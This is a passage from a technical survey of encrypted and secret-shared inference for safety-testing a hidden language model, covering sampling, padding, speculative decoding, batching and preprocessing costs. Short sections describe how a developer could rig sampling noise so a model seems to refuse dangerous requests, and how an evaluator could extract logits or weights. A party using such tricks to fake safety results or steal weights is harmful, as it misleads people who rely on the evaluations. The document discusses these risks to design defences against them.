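- "Lyon": (1 − b₂) × (1 − b₃) = 0

A tournament over GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens requires 50,256 comparisons in 16 successive levels. This makes it a poor fit for CKKS, where comparisons are slow.

CutMax, from Avitan, Baruch and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data*, avoids comparisons. It exaggerates the differences between the logits until only the largest matters:

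1. The server subtracts the mean from every logit, divides by a constant times the standard deviation, and adds 1. Logits above the mean end up above 1 and the others below it.
2. It raises every number to an odd power, which makes numbers above 1 much larger and shrinks those between 0 and 1.
3. It repeats both steps a few times, then divides every number by their sum.

In the example, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1.118. The table shows one pass with a constant of 2 and a power of 11, followed by the division.

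| Token | Logit | Standardised | 11th power | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1 | 1.22 | 9.2 | 3.1% |
| Paris | 2 | 1.67 | 283 | 96.8% |
| a | 0 | 0.78 | 0.06 | 0.02% |
| Lyon | −1 | 0.33 | 0.000005 | 0.00% |

A second pass raises the share of "Paris" above 99.9%. The number of passes hardly depends on the size of the vocabulary. Avitan and colleagues used four in their encrypted tests, which took 3.4 seconds for 32,768 tokens and 4.6 seconds for 151,936 on one H100. CutMax picked the right token for all 100 prompts with each vocabulary. (These tests used the powers 16, 4, 4 and 6. Even powers also work as long as the added 1 keeps the numbers positive.)

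Avitan and colleagues report that CutMax is 24 to 35 times as fast as the method in NEXUS, an earlier HE system. But the NEXUS times are for a batch of 32 inputs on four A100s. Per input, NEXUS took 2.5 seconds for about 30,000 tokens and 5.1 seconds for about 128,000. An evaluator running many questions at once might therefore gain little from CutMax.

### Drawing a token at random

The Gumbel-max trick turns any method for finding the largest logit into a method for sampling. For each candidate token, the server draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and adds −ln(−ln U) to the token's logit. Choosing the token with the largest total then selects each token with exactly its softmax probability.

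| Token | Logit | U | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Paris | 2 | 0.30 | −0.19 | 1.81 |
| a | 0 | 0.90 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Lyon | −1 | 0.50 | 0.37 | −0.63 |

This draw selects "a", which happens 8.7% of the time. Under HE, the server can generate the noise unencrypted and add it to the encrypted logits, so sampling takes only slightly longer than greedy choice.

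Inverse transform sampling uses one random number for the whole vocabulary. The server adds up the probabilities in order to get running totals of 0.237, 0.881, 0.968 and 1. It then draws a random number r, say 0.70, and selects the first token whose running total exceeds r. To do this under encryption, it tests whether r is at least as large as each of the first three totals, which gives 1, 0, 0. It adds a 1 at the front and a 0 at the end to make 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. Subtracting each entry from the one before gives the one-hot vector (0, 1, 0, 0), which selects "Paris".

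The server can run all the comparisons at once in different slots. To compute the running totals, it adds a copy of the probabilities shifted by one slot, then a copy of the result shifted by two, then by four, and so on. This takes two steps for four tokens and fifteen for 32,000.

In *Hyperion*, Lim, Liu and colleagues (2026) built an HE version of inverse transform sampling with only one successive comparison. It took 0.14 seconds on a GPU to choose from 32,000 tokens, about 24 times as fast as CutMax, although it starts from probabilities while CutMax starts from logits. The speed difference hardly matters when AR-HE takes 544 seconds per token. At Bel-0's speed of half a second per token, CutMax's 3.4 seconds would be far too slow, and even 0.14 seconds would be a noticeable share of the time.

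In *Tyche*, Folkerts and Tsoutsos studied sampling under TFHE, the scheme behind ROSETTA's lookup tables. TFHE can't efficiently divide by an encrypted number, so the server can't scale the scores to add up to 1. They tried three workarounds.

One method scales the random number instead. Suppose the scores are 1, 5, 2 and 2, with running totals of 1, 6, 8 and 10. The server draws a whole number from 0 to 15, multiplies it by the encrypted sum, 10, and compares the result with each running total multiplied by 16. Of the 16 possible draws, two select the first token, eight the second and three each of the others, so the first token's probability is 12.5% instead of 10%. A larger range would reduce this bias but require more precision, which makes TFHE slower.

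Another method replaces the encrypted sum with a fixed estimate based on typical data. This is faster, but the probabilities are wrong whenever the estimate is wrong.

The third method multiplies each score by its own random number and picks the token with the largest product. This favours likely tokens too much. With two tokens at 75% and 25%, and random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, it picks the first token 83% of the time. This bias partly offsets an opposite error in Tyche, where the server uses a squared function that is flatter than the exponential. The method also tracked the intended probabilities best as the vocabulary grew.

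On a 24-core processor, these methods took between 4 and 191 seconds for a vocabulary of 27 letters and symbols. For a vocabulary of 108, which is still hundreds of times smaller than a real one, the fixed guess took 124 seconds, the random products took 721 seconds, and the scaled method exceeded the software's precision limit.

### Top-k and top-p under encryption

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) developed a two-party top-k method in *CipherGPT*. The parties first shuffle the shared logits so that neither knows the final order. Suppose the shuffled logits are 0, 2, −1 and 1. The parties take the last number as a pivot, compare the others with it, and reveal that they are smaller, larger and smaller, respectively. This is safe because neither party knows which token each result belongs to. The pivot and the larger number are the top two, so for k = 2 the search ends. If more than k numbers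 remained, the parties would repeat the search among them. If fewer remained, they would look for the missing ones among the numbers smaller than the pivot.

CipherGPT took 3.3 seconds and 136 MB of traffic to select the top 100 of 50,257 tokens, compared with about 29 seconds and 2 GB for a standard sorting network. But in Hou and colleagues' itemised results, shuffling and selection add up to 5.3 seconds, with the same traffic. Temperature, softmax and the random draw add about 0.3 seconds. Together, these steps took less than 0.5% of the 24 minutes CipherGPT needed per word, but they would take longer than everything else in a system like PermLLM, which takes three seconds per token.

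Top-p sampling is harder because the number of tokens to keep depends on their probabilities, so the parties must rank the tokens and add up their probabilities, starting with the most likely. They could reduce the work by first selecting the 100 most likely tokens and ranking only those, provided that those 100 include every token top-p sampling would keep.

For HE, Avitan and colleagues propose a shortcut that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each logit and then runs CutMax. In 100,000 draws with p = 0.9, it never chose a token outside the nucleus, whereas the ordinary Gumbel-max trick did so 9.3% of the time. But this test doesn't show that the tokens inside the nucleus appear with the right frequencies.

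The four-token example suggests that they don't. "Paris" leads "the" by 1, and noise between 0 and 1 can't close that gap. The shortcut would always return "Paris", while true top-p sampling would return it only 66.5% of the time. Always choosing the most likely token would pass the test with no violations. An evaluator who wants to know how often a model gives a dangerous answer should check the full distribution before relying on this method.

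### Feeding a hidden token back into the model

To get the embedding of a hidden token, the server multiplies the one-hot vector by the embedding table. Suppose the embeddings are (1, 0) for "the", (3, 2) for "Paris", (0, 1) for "a" and (2, 2) for "Lyon". The vector (0, 1, 0, 0) then gives

0 × (1, 0) + 1 × (3, 2) + 0 × (0, 1) + 0 × (2, 2) = (3, 2).

For GPT-2 small, multiplying the one-hot vector by the embedding table takes 50,257 × 768 multiplications, or about 39 million, but uses few levels. Under CKKS, the vector's entries are only close to 0 and 1, so the result includes a little of the other tokens' embeddings.

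The embedding must then go into the right part of the encrypted state. AR-HE produces a copy of the embedding in every block of a ciphertext, uses a mask to zero all but the copy for the new position, and adds the result to the state. The server knows which position comes next, so the mask doesn't need to be encrypted.

If the evaluator knows the token, CipherGPT has another method, which keeps the embedding table secret. The developer encrypts each row of the table and sends the encrypted table to the evaluator once. For each token, the evaluator adds a random mask to the matching encrypted row and returns the result. If the row is (3, 2) and the mask is (5, 9), the developer decrypts (8, 11) and the evaluator keeps (−5, −9). These are shares of the embedding, and the developer can't tell which row the evaluator chose. For a 256-word prompt, this took 0.3 seconds and 8.4 MB, excluding the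 one-time transfer of the table.

### Who supplies the randomness

A developer who controls the noise can steer the answers without seeing them. Adding 1,000 to the noise for "Sorry" at the first step would make every answer begin like a refusal, so the model would seem to refuse dangerous requests and look safer than it is. An evaluator who controls the noise could instead force unlikely tokens until the model produced something alarming.

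The evaluator could also use its control to learn about the weights. In inverse transform sampling, it could run the same prompt with different values of r to find the boundary where the output changes from one token to the next. Each run can halve the remaining uncertainty, so 20 runs locate the boundary to within about one part in a million. With enough boundaries, the evaluator could reconstruct the logits and attempt Carlini and colleagues' attack.

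Hou and colleagues let the client draw the random number. The server's part of the shuffle hides from the client where the chosen token lies in the list of running totals. This limits what the client learns from each draw, but it doesn't stop the client from choosing the number deliberately instead of at random.

The parties can use secret sharing to draw r jointly. Suppose numbers wrap around at 100, and the developer secretly draws 63 and the evaluator 85. The parties treat these as shares of a number that neither knows. The total is 148, which wraps to 48, so r is 0.48 and the draw selects "Paris". If at least one party draws honestly, every value of r is equally likely, whatever the other party chooses.

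This is harder under HE if the server needs the noise in readable form. The parties can instead agree on a seed, a short random number from which a standard algorithm generates all the noise:

1. Before receiving any questions, the developer draws a seed, say 63, attaches a long random string and sends the evaluator a cryptographic hash of both. The hash doesn't reveal the seed, but it prevents the developer from changing it later.
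2. The evaluator draws its own seed, say 85, and sends it to the developer.
3. The developer adds the two, gets 48 after wrapping, and uses this joint seed for the whole test.
4. After the test, the developer reveals 63 and the random string, and the evaluator checks the hash.

Without the first step, the developer could wait for the evaluator's 85 and choose 15 to make the joint seed 0. Real seeds would be much longer, so that nobody could guess them. Revealing the seed afterwards gives the evaluator some information about the probabilities, so the developer may prefer to reveal it only to an independent auditor.

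The hash doesn't prove that the server used the seed. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that sampled text is reproducible if the weights, context, sampling settings, seed and numerical environment stay the same. The evaluator could therefore mix public questions into the test, and an auditor with access to the weights could later rerun them. The server can't tell which encrypted questions are public, so it would risk being caught if it cheated on any question. Small differences would not prove cheating, because encrypted arithmetic can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied.

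The parties also need a rule for interrupted runs. Otherwise, a party that dislikes an answer could claim a technical fault and ask for a new seed. Restarting with the same seed removes that incentive. Greedy choice avoids the problem because it uses no randomness, but it shows only one of the many answers a customer might get.

### When to stop

A model ends its answer by generating a special end-of-text token. A server that can't read the tokens can't detect when this happens, so AR-HE generates a preset number of tokens. The evaluator decrypts them all and discards everything after the end-of-text token. The developer learns the length of the prompt and the number of tokens requested, but not the length of the real answer.

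Under MPC, the parties can stop earlier by revealing one bit at each step. The one-hot vector already contains a shared entry for the end-of-text token, and opening that entry shows whether the answer is over. This takes very little communication, but the developer learns the exact length of every answer. Refusals are often shorter than answers that give instructions, so the lengths could reveal which questions the model answered.

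The parties can limit the leak by checking whether the output has ended only at agreed lengths. They keep a shared flag that changes from 0 to 1 when the model chooses the end-of-text token and then stays at 1. If the flag is f and the current end-of-text entry is e, the new flag is f + e − fe, which takes one secure multiplication per token. The parties open the flag only at the agreed lengths.

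In this example, a test has 100 answers, of which 70 are 100 tokens long, 25 are 300 and five are 1,000. The last column uses Park and colleagues' projection of 33 seconds per token for Llama-2-7B.

| Possible stopping points | Tokens generated | Compared with no padding | Developer learns about each answer | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After any token | 19,500 | 1.0 times | Exact length | 7.4 |
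| 125, 250, 500 or 1,000 | 26,250 | 1.3 times | One of four ranges | 10.0 |
| 250, 500, 750 or 1,000 | 35,000 | 1.8 times | One of four ranges | 13.4 |
| 1,000 only | 100,000 | 5.1 times | Nothing | 38.2 |

Placing checkpoints at doubling distances works better here than spacing them evenly, because most answers are short. Both plans have four possible stopping points, so each reveals at most two bits per answer, compared with about ten bits for an exact length between 1 and 1,000.

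Padding can increase the work by more than it increases the token count, because later tokens attend to a longer context. With a 64-token prompt, the traffic formula fitted to PUMA's measurements gives about 18 GB of traffic for a 200-token answer and about 137 GB for a 1,000-token answer. Padding the shorter answer to 1,000 tokens would therefore make it five times as long and increase its traffic almost eightfold.

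Under HE, only the evaluator can decrypt the flag, so it must come online at each checkpoint and tell the server whether to continue. This is a security problem with CKKS because a decrypted number contains a small error that depends on the secret key, and a server that sees enough reactions to decrypted values may be able to recover the key. Kanpak and Unat's security proof therefore doesn't cover an evaluator who stops, retries or publishes a token based on a decrypted value. Rounding the result isn't enough, because the error can change which of two nearly tied tokens wins. The known remedy is to add random noise much larger than the error to the output, but choosing how much requires a proven limit on the error, which Kanpak and Unat did not establish.

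The evaluator can avoid such signals by setting a separate limit for each question before the test. A multiple-choice question may need only one token, while a request for a program may need a thousand. The developer would learn roughly what kind of answer each question calls for, but not how the model responded.

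## Getting several tokens from one secure pass

In the systems described so far, each decoding step produces one token. A secure pass can often process several tokens in little more time than it takes to process one. An evaluator can therefore guess the next few tokens of an answer and have the secret model check them all at once, or run many test questions together.

### Why extra tokens take so little time

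In *An Efficient Private GPT Never Autoregressively Decodes*, Li, Guan and colleagues timed decoding steps in two-party hybrids of HE and MPC. With FLAN-T5-XL, a 3-billion-parameter model, a pass over four tokens took about as long as a pass over one. Eight tokens took 1.2 times as long as one, and 16 took 1.5 times as long.

Each part of the running time responds differently to extra tokens:

- **Waiting for messages** takes the same time, because the number of rounds hardly changes.
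- **Homomorphic computation** grows slowly. A ciphertext in these systems typically holds 8,192 numbers, and one FLAN-T5-XL vector fills only 2,048 of them.
- **Sending data** under MPC grows in proportion to the number of tokens, but it is a small part of the total when there are only a few.

The advantage is therefore largest on slow networks. Across several models, when the one-way network delay was 80 milliseconds, a pass over 16 tokens took 1.07 to 1.40 times as long as a pass over one token, compared with 1.26 to 1.77 times as long when the delay was 1 millisecond.

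The benefit shrinks further when waiting is a small part of the total time. In PUMA's tests on a local network, each extra input token added about 20 seconds, so eight tokens would take roughly three times as long as one. On fast GPUs, the benefit lasts to higher token counts. Ma and colleagues ran LLaMA-7B on 16 tokens in 5.6 seconds and on 64 in 8.9. With the smaller BERT-base, going from 32 to 128 tokens doubled the time, but going from 128 to 512, also a fourfold increase, made it 4.6 times as long. Extra tokens also use up key material, which grew from 69 GB to 134 GB between the two LLaMA-7B runs.

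Under CKKS, the limit depends on the data layout. In Kanpak and Unat's layout, a few extra tokens could share most of the bootstraps outside attention, but wider models fit fewer tokens into each ciphertext. Cachemir has less room for extra tokens because it already fills the spare slots with copies of the current token to speed up matrix products. CryptoGen uses one layout for long prompts and another for single tokens, so a short group of tokens would probably need a third layout.

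### Drafting with a public model

Li, Guan and colleagues use this spare capacity for speculative decoding, a method from ordinary text generation in which a small model drafts tokens for a large one to check. In their version, called POST, one decoding step works as follows:

1. The evaluator runs a public model on its own computer to draft several tokens. At each position, it records the probability q that the public model gave every token in the vocabulary.
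2. The parties run the secret model on all the drafts in one secure pass. This gives them shares of the secret model's probabilities, p, at each position and at the one after the last draft.
3. A private test accepts each drafted token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)).
4. The evaluator keeps the drafts before the first rejection and discards the rest, because they continue from a token that is no longer there.
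5. It replaces the rejected token with a random draw in which each token's weight is p − q, or zero if that is negative. If the test accepted every draft, the evaluator draws one extra token from p at the next position.

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is" and the public model drafts "Paris and it". The test draws a random number r between 0 and 1 for each drafted token and accepts the token if r × q is less than p.

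| Draft | q | p | Chance of acceptance | r | r × q | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.50 | 0.64 | 100% | 0.90 | 0.45 | Accepted |
| and | 0.60 | 0.45 | 75% | 0.40 | 0.24 | Accepted |
| it | 0.50 | 0.20 | 40% | 0.70 | 0.35 | Rejected |

To replace "it", the evaluator needs the probabilities of the other candidates. Suppose there are only four:

| Candidate | q | p | p − q, if positive | Chance as replacement |
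|---|---|---|---|---|
| it | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| its | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 75% |
| has | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 25% |

If the draw selects "its", one secure pass has produced three tokens, "Paris and its".

This procedure gives every token exactly the probability it has in the secret model. For example, the public model drafts "its" 10% of the time, and the test always accepts it. The test rejects 40% of all drafts at this position, and 75% of the replacements are "its", which adds another 30%. The total is 40%, which is p. In general, a token appears as an accepted draft with probability min(p, q) and as a replacement with probability max(0, p − q), and these add up to p. As *Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) notes, the method is exact for any source of proposals, so a poor public model slows generation but doesn't change the results.

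### Running the test privately

Comparing r × q with p avoids a division, which would be slow under MPC. The evaluator knows r and q, so it can compute r × q on its own and subtract its share of p. The developer negates its share of p. The two parties then hold shares of r × q − p for every token in the vocabulary.

The evaluator needs only the drafted token's entry from the developer's list, but the developer must not learn which token that is. The evaluator uses oblivious transfer, a protocol for fetching one item from another party's list without revealing which. The developer masks its list first, so the evaluator gets only a share of the chosen item. The parties then need one secure comparison per draft instead of one for each of 32,000 tokens. A second transfer gives the evaluator the secret model's probabilities at the position where it needs a new token.

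With Vicuna-7B and eight drafts, the private test took 1.45 seconds, compared with 28.26 seconds for a version that compared before selecting. One layer of the model took 8.67 seconds, and Vicuna-7B has 32 layers, so the test adds about half a percent to the time of the pass.

### Measured speedups

Li, Guan and colleagues tested two secret models, Vicuna-7B and FLAN-T5-XL, with small public models as drafters. They trained the drafters to imitate the secret models' outputs on data that need not be secret. About a million tokens were enough, which they estimate would cost about $10 through a commercial service. The table shows the share of drafts accepted before and after this training.

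| Secret model and drafter | Database queries | School maths | Python code | Finance questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, LLaMA-160M | 30% → 59% | 54% → 69% | 41% → 67% | 58% → 65% |
| FLAN-T5-XL, T5-efficient-base | 58% → 69% | 39% → 62% | 58% → 80% | 30% → 69% |
| FLAN-T5-XL, FLAN-T5-base | 74% → 78% | 71% → 75% | 82% → 84% | 64% → 77% |

Generation was reportedly 2.1 to 6.0 times as fast as ordinary secure decoding on two simulated networks, one with 1 Gbps of bandwidth and a one-way delay of 10 milliseconds, the other with 400 Mbps and 40 milliseconds.

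The upper figure may be optimistic. If each draft has the same chance a of acceptance, a pass with n drafts produces (1 − aⁿ⁺¹)/(1 − a) tokens on average. Dividing this by the measured increase in time per pass gives the following estimates.

| Chance of acceptance | 4 drafts | 8 drafts | 16 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times as fast | 1.2 | 0.95 |
| 60% | 2.3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 84% | 3.6 | 4.1 | 4.0 |

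A speedup of 6.0 is possible if accepted drafts come in long runs, or if the network is so slow that extra tokens add almost no time. The slides for the paper give a range of 2 to 5. For comparison, *Parallel Token Prediction for Language Models* (2025) reports a speedup of 2.4 without encryption, with 4.2 accepted tokens per step.

### Does drafting suit evaluations?

The chance of acceptance measures how much the two models' predictions overlap. It is likely to be high for grammar, common phrases and boilerplate code. An evaluator looking for dangerous capabilities cares most about steps that public models can't do, and the test will often reject drafts of those steps. *Hybrid Verified Decoding* (2026) describes a similar problem in ordinary generation. Draft quality depends strongly on the current point in the text, and an early rejection wastes the computation spent on checking, even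 if the draft took little computation to produce. A pass still produces one token if the test rejects every draft, but with eight drafts it takes about 20% longer than an ordinary step.

Li, Guan and colleagues suggest that the developer supply a better drafter, such as a smaller model from the same series, and argue that this doesn't harm the developer's privacy. Their argument is less convincing for a model with dangerous capabilities, because a drafter that imitates it well in those areas would have some of the same capabilities. A cautious developer would train the drafter only on harmless text, so its acceptance rate would be low in the parts of the test that matter most.

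Some systems accept more drafts by loosening the acceptance rule, but then the output no longer follows the secret model's probabilities. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, found that such methods raised the success rate of attacks on the model's safeguards much faster than they reduced its usefulness. A safety test should therefore use the exact rule. Otherwise, testers may mistake weaknesses introduced by the looser rule for weaknesses in the secret model.

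The exact rule also assumes an honest evaluator. In POST, the evaluator chooses r, and setting it to zero would make the test accept any draft that has nonzero probability under the secret model. A dishonest evaluator could write an alarming answer itself and present it as the model's. Drawing r jointly would not prevent this, because the evaluator also supplies q and could understate it.

A stricter version solves both problems. The parties use shared randomness to choose the secret model's token at every position under MPC, and accept a drafted token only if it matches. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes this rule for ordinary generation. However, the stricter version accepts fewer drafts. At the third position in the example, two independent draws would match only 22% of the time, whereas POST's rule accepts 60% of drafts. The parties would also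 have to choose a token at every drafted position.

### What accepted and rejected drafts reveal

The evaluator sees the secret model's full probabilities at only one position per pass. Li, Guan and colleagues argue that it therefore learns less than in ordinary secure decoding that reveals them at every token. Seeing fewer probabilities slows the extraction of the last weight matrix but doesn't prevent it. At 2.5 tokens per pass, an evaluator would need about 10,000 generated tokens instead of 4,100 to collect enough probability lists for a model of width 4,096. The evaluator also sees the test results for drafts after the first rejection, which reveal a few bits per pass about text that the model never produced.

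The developer doesn't see the drafts or the test results, but it can count the passes. If it knows the answer's length and sees few passes, it can infer that the answer was easy for the public model to predict. The KV cache can reveal more, because it contains keys and values for every draft, including the rejected ones. If the parties delete the rejected drafts' entries openly, the developer learns how many drafts the test accepted in each pass. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) shows that such patterns can leak users' private inputs in ordinary services.

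The parties could instead keep every entry and hide the rejected ones with a secret mask. With eight draft tokens and 60% acceptance, each pass would add nine entries to the cache for about 2.5 tokens of text. The cache would then grow 3.6 times as fast as the text, and attention would slow down accordingly.

### Running many questions together

Test questions are independent of each other, so the parties can process one token from each in the same pass. Because all the questions come from one evaluator, they can also share a ciphertext under the same key.

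Pentyala, Golob and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug-Target Interaction Prediction*, give a simple formula for the benefit. With B items in a batch, the time per item is

computing time / B + rounds × delay / B + data per item / bandwidth.

Here the computing time is for the whole batch, and it grows more slowly than B as long as the GPU has spare capacity. The waiting time per item shrinks as the batch grows, but each item still adds its own data to send, so the last term sets a minimum time per item. The paper's model, which predicts how strongly a drug binds to a protein, needs 37 rounds for any batch size. With a delay of 1 millisecond per round, an item run alone waits 37 milliseconds, while a batch of 1,000 waits 0.037 milliseconds per item. In a competition with batches of 64, the system took 9.2 milliseconds per prediction. The formula also applies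 to language models, but the speed does not carry over because this network is small and its weights are public.

In PermLLM, generating one token takes 2.8 seconds of waiting and 0.16 seconds to send 20 MB. If computing time stays negligible, batching 64 questions into one pass would take 2.8 + 64 × 0.16 = 13.0 seconds and produce 64 tokens, or about 0.2 seconds per token. But each answer would gain one token every 13 seconds instead of every three.

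Memory limits the size of the batch, because every question needs its own KV cache. Each of ChatGLM-6B's 28 layers stores a key and a value for every token, each made up of 4,096 numbers. At 8 bytes per number, one party's share of the cache takes up 1.8 MB per token. With 50-token prompts and 200-token answers, the caches for 64 questions take up 29 GB. The model's weights take up about 50 GB, also at 8 bytes per number. Together they would fill an 80 GB GPU and leave no room for intermediate results. With 1,000-token answers, the caches would take up 123 GB, and at most 15 questions would fit alongside the weights.

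Ordinary servers have the same limit. *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (2025) found that throughput levelled off at large batch sizes, which fits with growing caches straining GPU memory.

Homomorphic systems run out of memory sooner. Kanpak and Unat's layout can fit 16 new tokens of GPT-2 small in one ciphertext, one from each of 16 questions. But the GPU can hold only 64 positions in total, which leaves four per question, including the prompt. Yu, Zhou and colleagues point out that packing several inputs into each ciphertext, as MOAI does, also multiplies the memory needed for the model's weights by the batch size. Inputs of different lengths are also difficult for this layout.

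### Latency and throughput

Latency is the time one answer takes, and throughput is the number of tokens the system produces per hour. Drafting reduces latency, while batching raises throughput but usually makes each answer slower. The table shows estimates for drafting and batching in the PermLLM example, assuming eight drafts with 60% acceptance and enough memory.

| | Seconds per pass | Seconds per token of one answer | Tokens per hour |
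|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1,200 |
| One question, with drafts | 4.2 | 1.7 | 2,100 |
| 64 questions | 13.0 | 13.0 | 17,700 |
| 64 questions, with drafts | 95.0 | 38.4 | 6,000 |

Combining the two is counterproductive here. With 64 questions, sending data already takes most of the time, and every rejected draft adds data without producing a token.

A suite of short questions needs high throughput, but individual answers can be slow because nobody needs any particular one early. After processing the prompts, the system could generate one-token answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions in about three and a half minutes, using batches of 64.

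A long agent task needs low latency because the model works towards a goal in many steps, each of which depends on the ones before. At three seconds per token, a 5,000-token task takes 4.2 hours, and drafting could reduce that to about 2.4 hours. Running 64 attempts together would let the evaluator measure how often the model succeeds, but the first result would take 18 hours.

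## Random material prepared in advance

In most MPC systems, every token the model processes uses up correlated randomness, including draft tokens that the test later rejects. The parties can prepare this material in the offline phase because its form depends only on which operations the model performs and in what order, not on the question. Systems that run entirely under HE, such as AR-HE and Bel-0, don't need it because their keys work for any number of tokens.

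### Why a triple works only once

In the earlier multiplication of 42 by 15, where numbers wrap around at 100, the parties used the triple a = 30, b = 8 and c = 40 and revealed the differences 12 and 7. The product is (30 + 12) × (8 + 7), which expands to 30 × 8 + 12 × 8 + 7 × 30 + 12 × 7. The parties hold shares of 30, 8 and 30 × 8, and both know 12 and 7, so they can compute their shares of the result without further messages.

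Now suppose they use a = 30 again to mask another secret, 50. They reveal 50 − 30 = 20. Comparing this with the earlier 12 shows that the second secret is 8 larger than the first, so a party that knows one secret can work out the other.

Reusing a mask for the same secret is safe because the parties only reveal the same difference again. Weights never change, so the parties can mask each weight once, as PermLLM does. Each token then needs fresh masks for its own numbers and fresh products of those masks with the weights' masks.

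The need for random material matters more for generation than for a single long pass. To multiply two matrices, the parties can use a matrix triple, which is two random matrices and their product. With 128 tokens and a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, the triple contains about 18 million random numbers and covers 2.1 billion multiplications. With one token, it still contains almost 17 million numbers, nearly all of them used to mask the weights, but covers only 17 million multiplications. *MPC-Minimized Secure LLM Inference* (Rathee, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that multiplications therefore dominate decoding time in three-server and dealer-based systems. When the same kinds of system processed 2,048 tokens at once, comparisons and similar operations took over 88% of the time.

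### Making triples without a dealer

A dealer can draw a and b, compute c, and send each party its three shares. Without a dealer, the developer draws its own shares a₁ and b₁, and the evaluator draws a₂ and b₂. The product they need is a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁. Each party can compute one of the first two terms alone, but a₁b₂ and a₂b₁ each multiply one party's share by the other's.

Oblivious transfer (OT) can produce shares of such a term. It lets one party fetch an item from the other's list without revealing which item it fetched. Suppose the developer holds 6 and the evaluator holds 5, which is 101 in binary. For each binary digit, the developer draws a random number and offers a choice between that number and a larger one. The larger number adds 6 for the rightmost digit, 12 for the middle digit and 24 for the leftmost. The evaluator takes the larger number where its digit is 1 and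 the smaller where it is 0.

| Evaluator's digit | Offer for 0 | Offer for 1 | Evaluator takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ones) | 20 | 26 | 26 |
| 0 (twos) | 50 | 62 | 50 |
| 1 (fours) | 71 | 95 | 95 |

The evaluator's numbers add up to 171, which wraps to 71. The developer negates the sum of its random numbers and keeps the result, −141, which wraps to 59. These are shares of 30, the correct product. With 64-bit numbers, each mixed term takes 64 transfers, so a triple takes 128.

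A single transfer requires slow public-key cryptography. OT extension performs only about a hundred transfers this way, then uses fast ciphers to turn them into millions. Each of the resulting transfers takes about 16 bytes of traffic plus the masked offers. Silent OT removes most of those 16 bytes. The parties run a short protocol that gives each of them a small seed, then expand the seeds on their own machines into long lists of matching random values. Silent OT is therefore a pseudorandom correlation generator (PCG). Other PCGs expand seeds directly into triples.

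With HE, the developer encrypts its shares, and the evaluator multiplies them by its own, adds a mask and sends the result back. One ciphertext can serve thousands of triples. The table gives rough estimates for 64-bit numbers at the usual security level.

| Source | Outsider to trust | Traffic per triple | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dealer | Dealer, who must not collude with either side | 24 bytes to each party | Very little |
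| OT extension | None | 2.6 kB | 128 transfers |
| Silent OT | None | 0.5 kB | 128 transfers and seed expansion |
| HE | None | 0.1–0.3 kB | Encrypted multiplication |
| PCG for triples | None | Almost none after set-up | Heavy seed expansion |

At ten million transfers per second, generating a million separate triples with OT would take about 13 seconds. *Ironman* (2025) proposes speeding up OT extension with hardware placed next to a computer's memory. HE sends less data than OT but takes more computation. Rathee and colleagues report that multiplications account for up to 95% of the running time in BumbleBee, which uses HE for matrix products. PCGs also replace traffic with substantial computation, according to *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2026).

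### Keys for comparisons and lookups

SIGMA multiplies matrices with triples and does most other operations with function secret sharing (FSS). The basic building block of FSS is a pair of keys for a function that is 1 at one hidden position and 0 everywhere else. The simplest keys would be two tables of random bits that differ only at that position. If the positions run from 0 to 3 and the hidden one is 2, one party might get 1, 0, 1, 1 and the other 1, 0, 0, 1. Each party looks up the revealed masked number in its own table, and the two bits differ only if the number is 2. For 16-bit numbers, each table would take 8 kB.

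A tree of seeds makes the keys much smaller. Each party starts with its own random seed and uses a cipher to expand it into two new seeds, one for each half of the table, then repeats this until it reaches single entries. At every level, the dealer gives both parties the same correction, which makes their seeds identical in the half without the hidden position, so all entries in that half match. In Pentyala and colleagues' key-generation algorithm, the dealer follows only the path to the hidden position, so its work grows with the number of input bits instead of the number of entries. By the formula in *KORD* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a key for a 16-bit input and a 64-bit output is 284 bytes.

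*Sigma* (Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues, 2024) builds comparisons and table lookups from such keys. For GeLU, the parties first compute a simpler function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. They then subtract a small correction, which they look up in a table of 256 entries. The GPU version uses one key for three comparisons by applying it to the same revealed number shifted by known amounts. This is safe because it reveals nothing new. Reusing the key makes the material for a GeLU 1.8 times smaller but requires 1.5 times as much cipher work.

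GPT-2 small needs 4.7 million GeLUs for 128 tokens, so even small keys add up to a lot of material. The table shows the size of one party's material for one pass over 128 tokens. The dealer has to supply about twice as much in total.

| Model | Keys | Making them | Sending them at 9.4 Gbps | Online phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 14.3 GB | 1.3 s | 12.2 s | 1.5 s |
| Llama-2-7B | 255 GB | 20.1 s | 217 s | 23.1 s |
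| Llama-2-13B | 419 GB | 40.6 s | 357 s | 37.6 s |

Sending the keys takes more than 80% of the total time for Llama-2-7B. The keys must also be copied from a machine's main memory to its GPU, and this transfer took half of the online time for BERT-large.

### How much a long answer uses

Multiplying 255 GB by the number of tokens gives 255 TB for 1,000 tokens and 25,500 TB for 100,000. These totals would be right only if generating each token took one pass over exactly 128 tokens. A better estimate would count the material needed per pass separately from the material needed per token.

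Ma and colleagues measured SIGMA's keys for LLaMA-7B at three input lengths: 71.63 GB for 16 tokens, 95.74 GB for 32 and 146.10 GB for 64. For L tokens, these figures fit the formula

48.2 + 1.44 L + 0.00139 L² GB.

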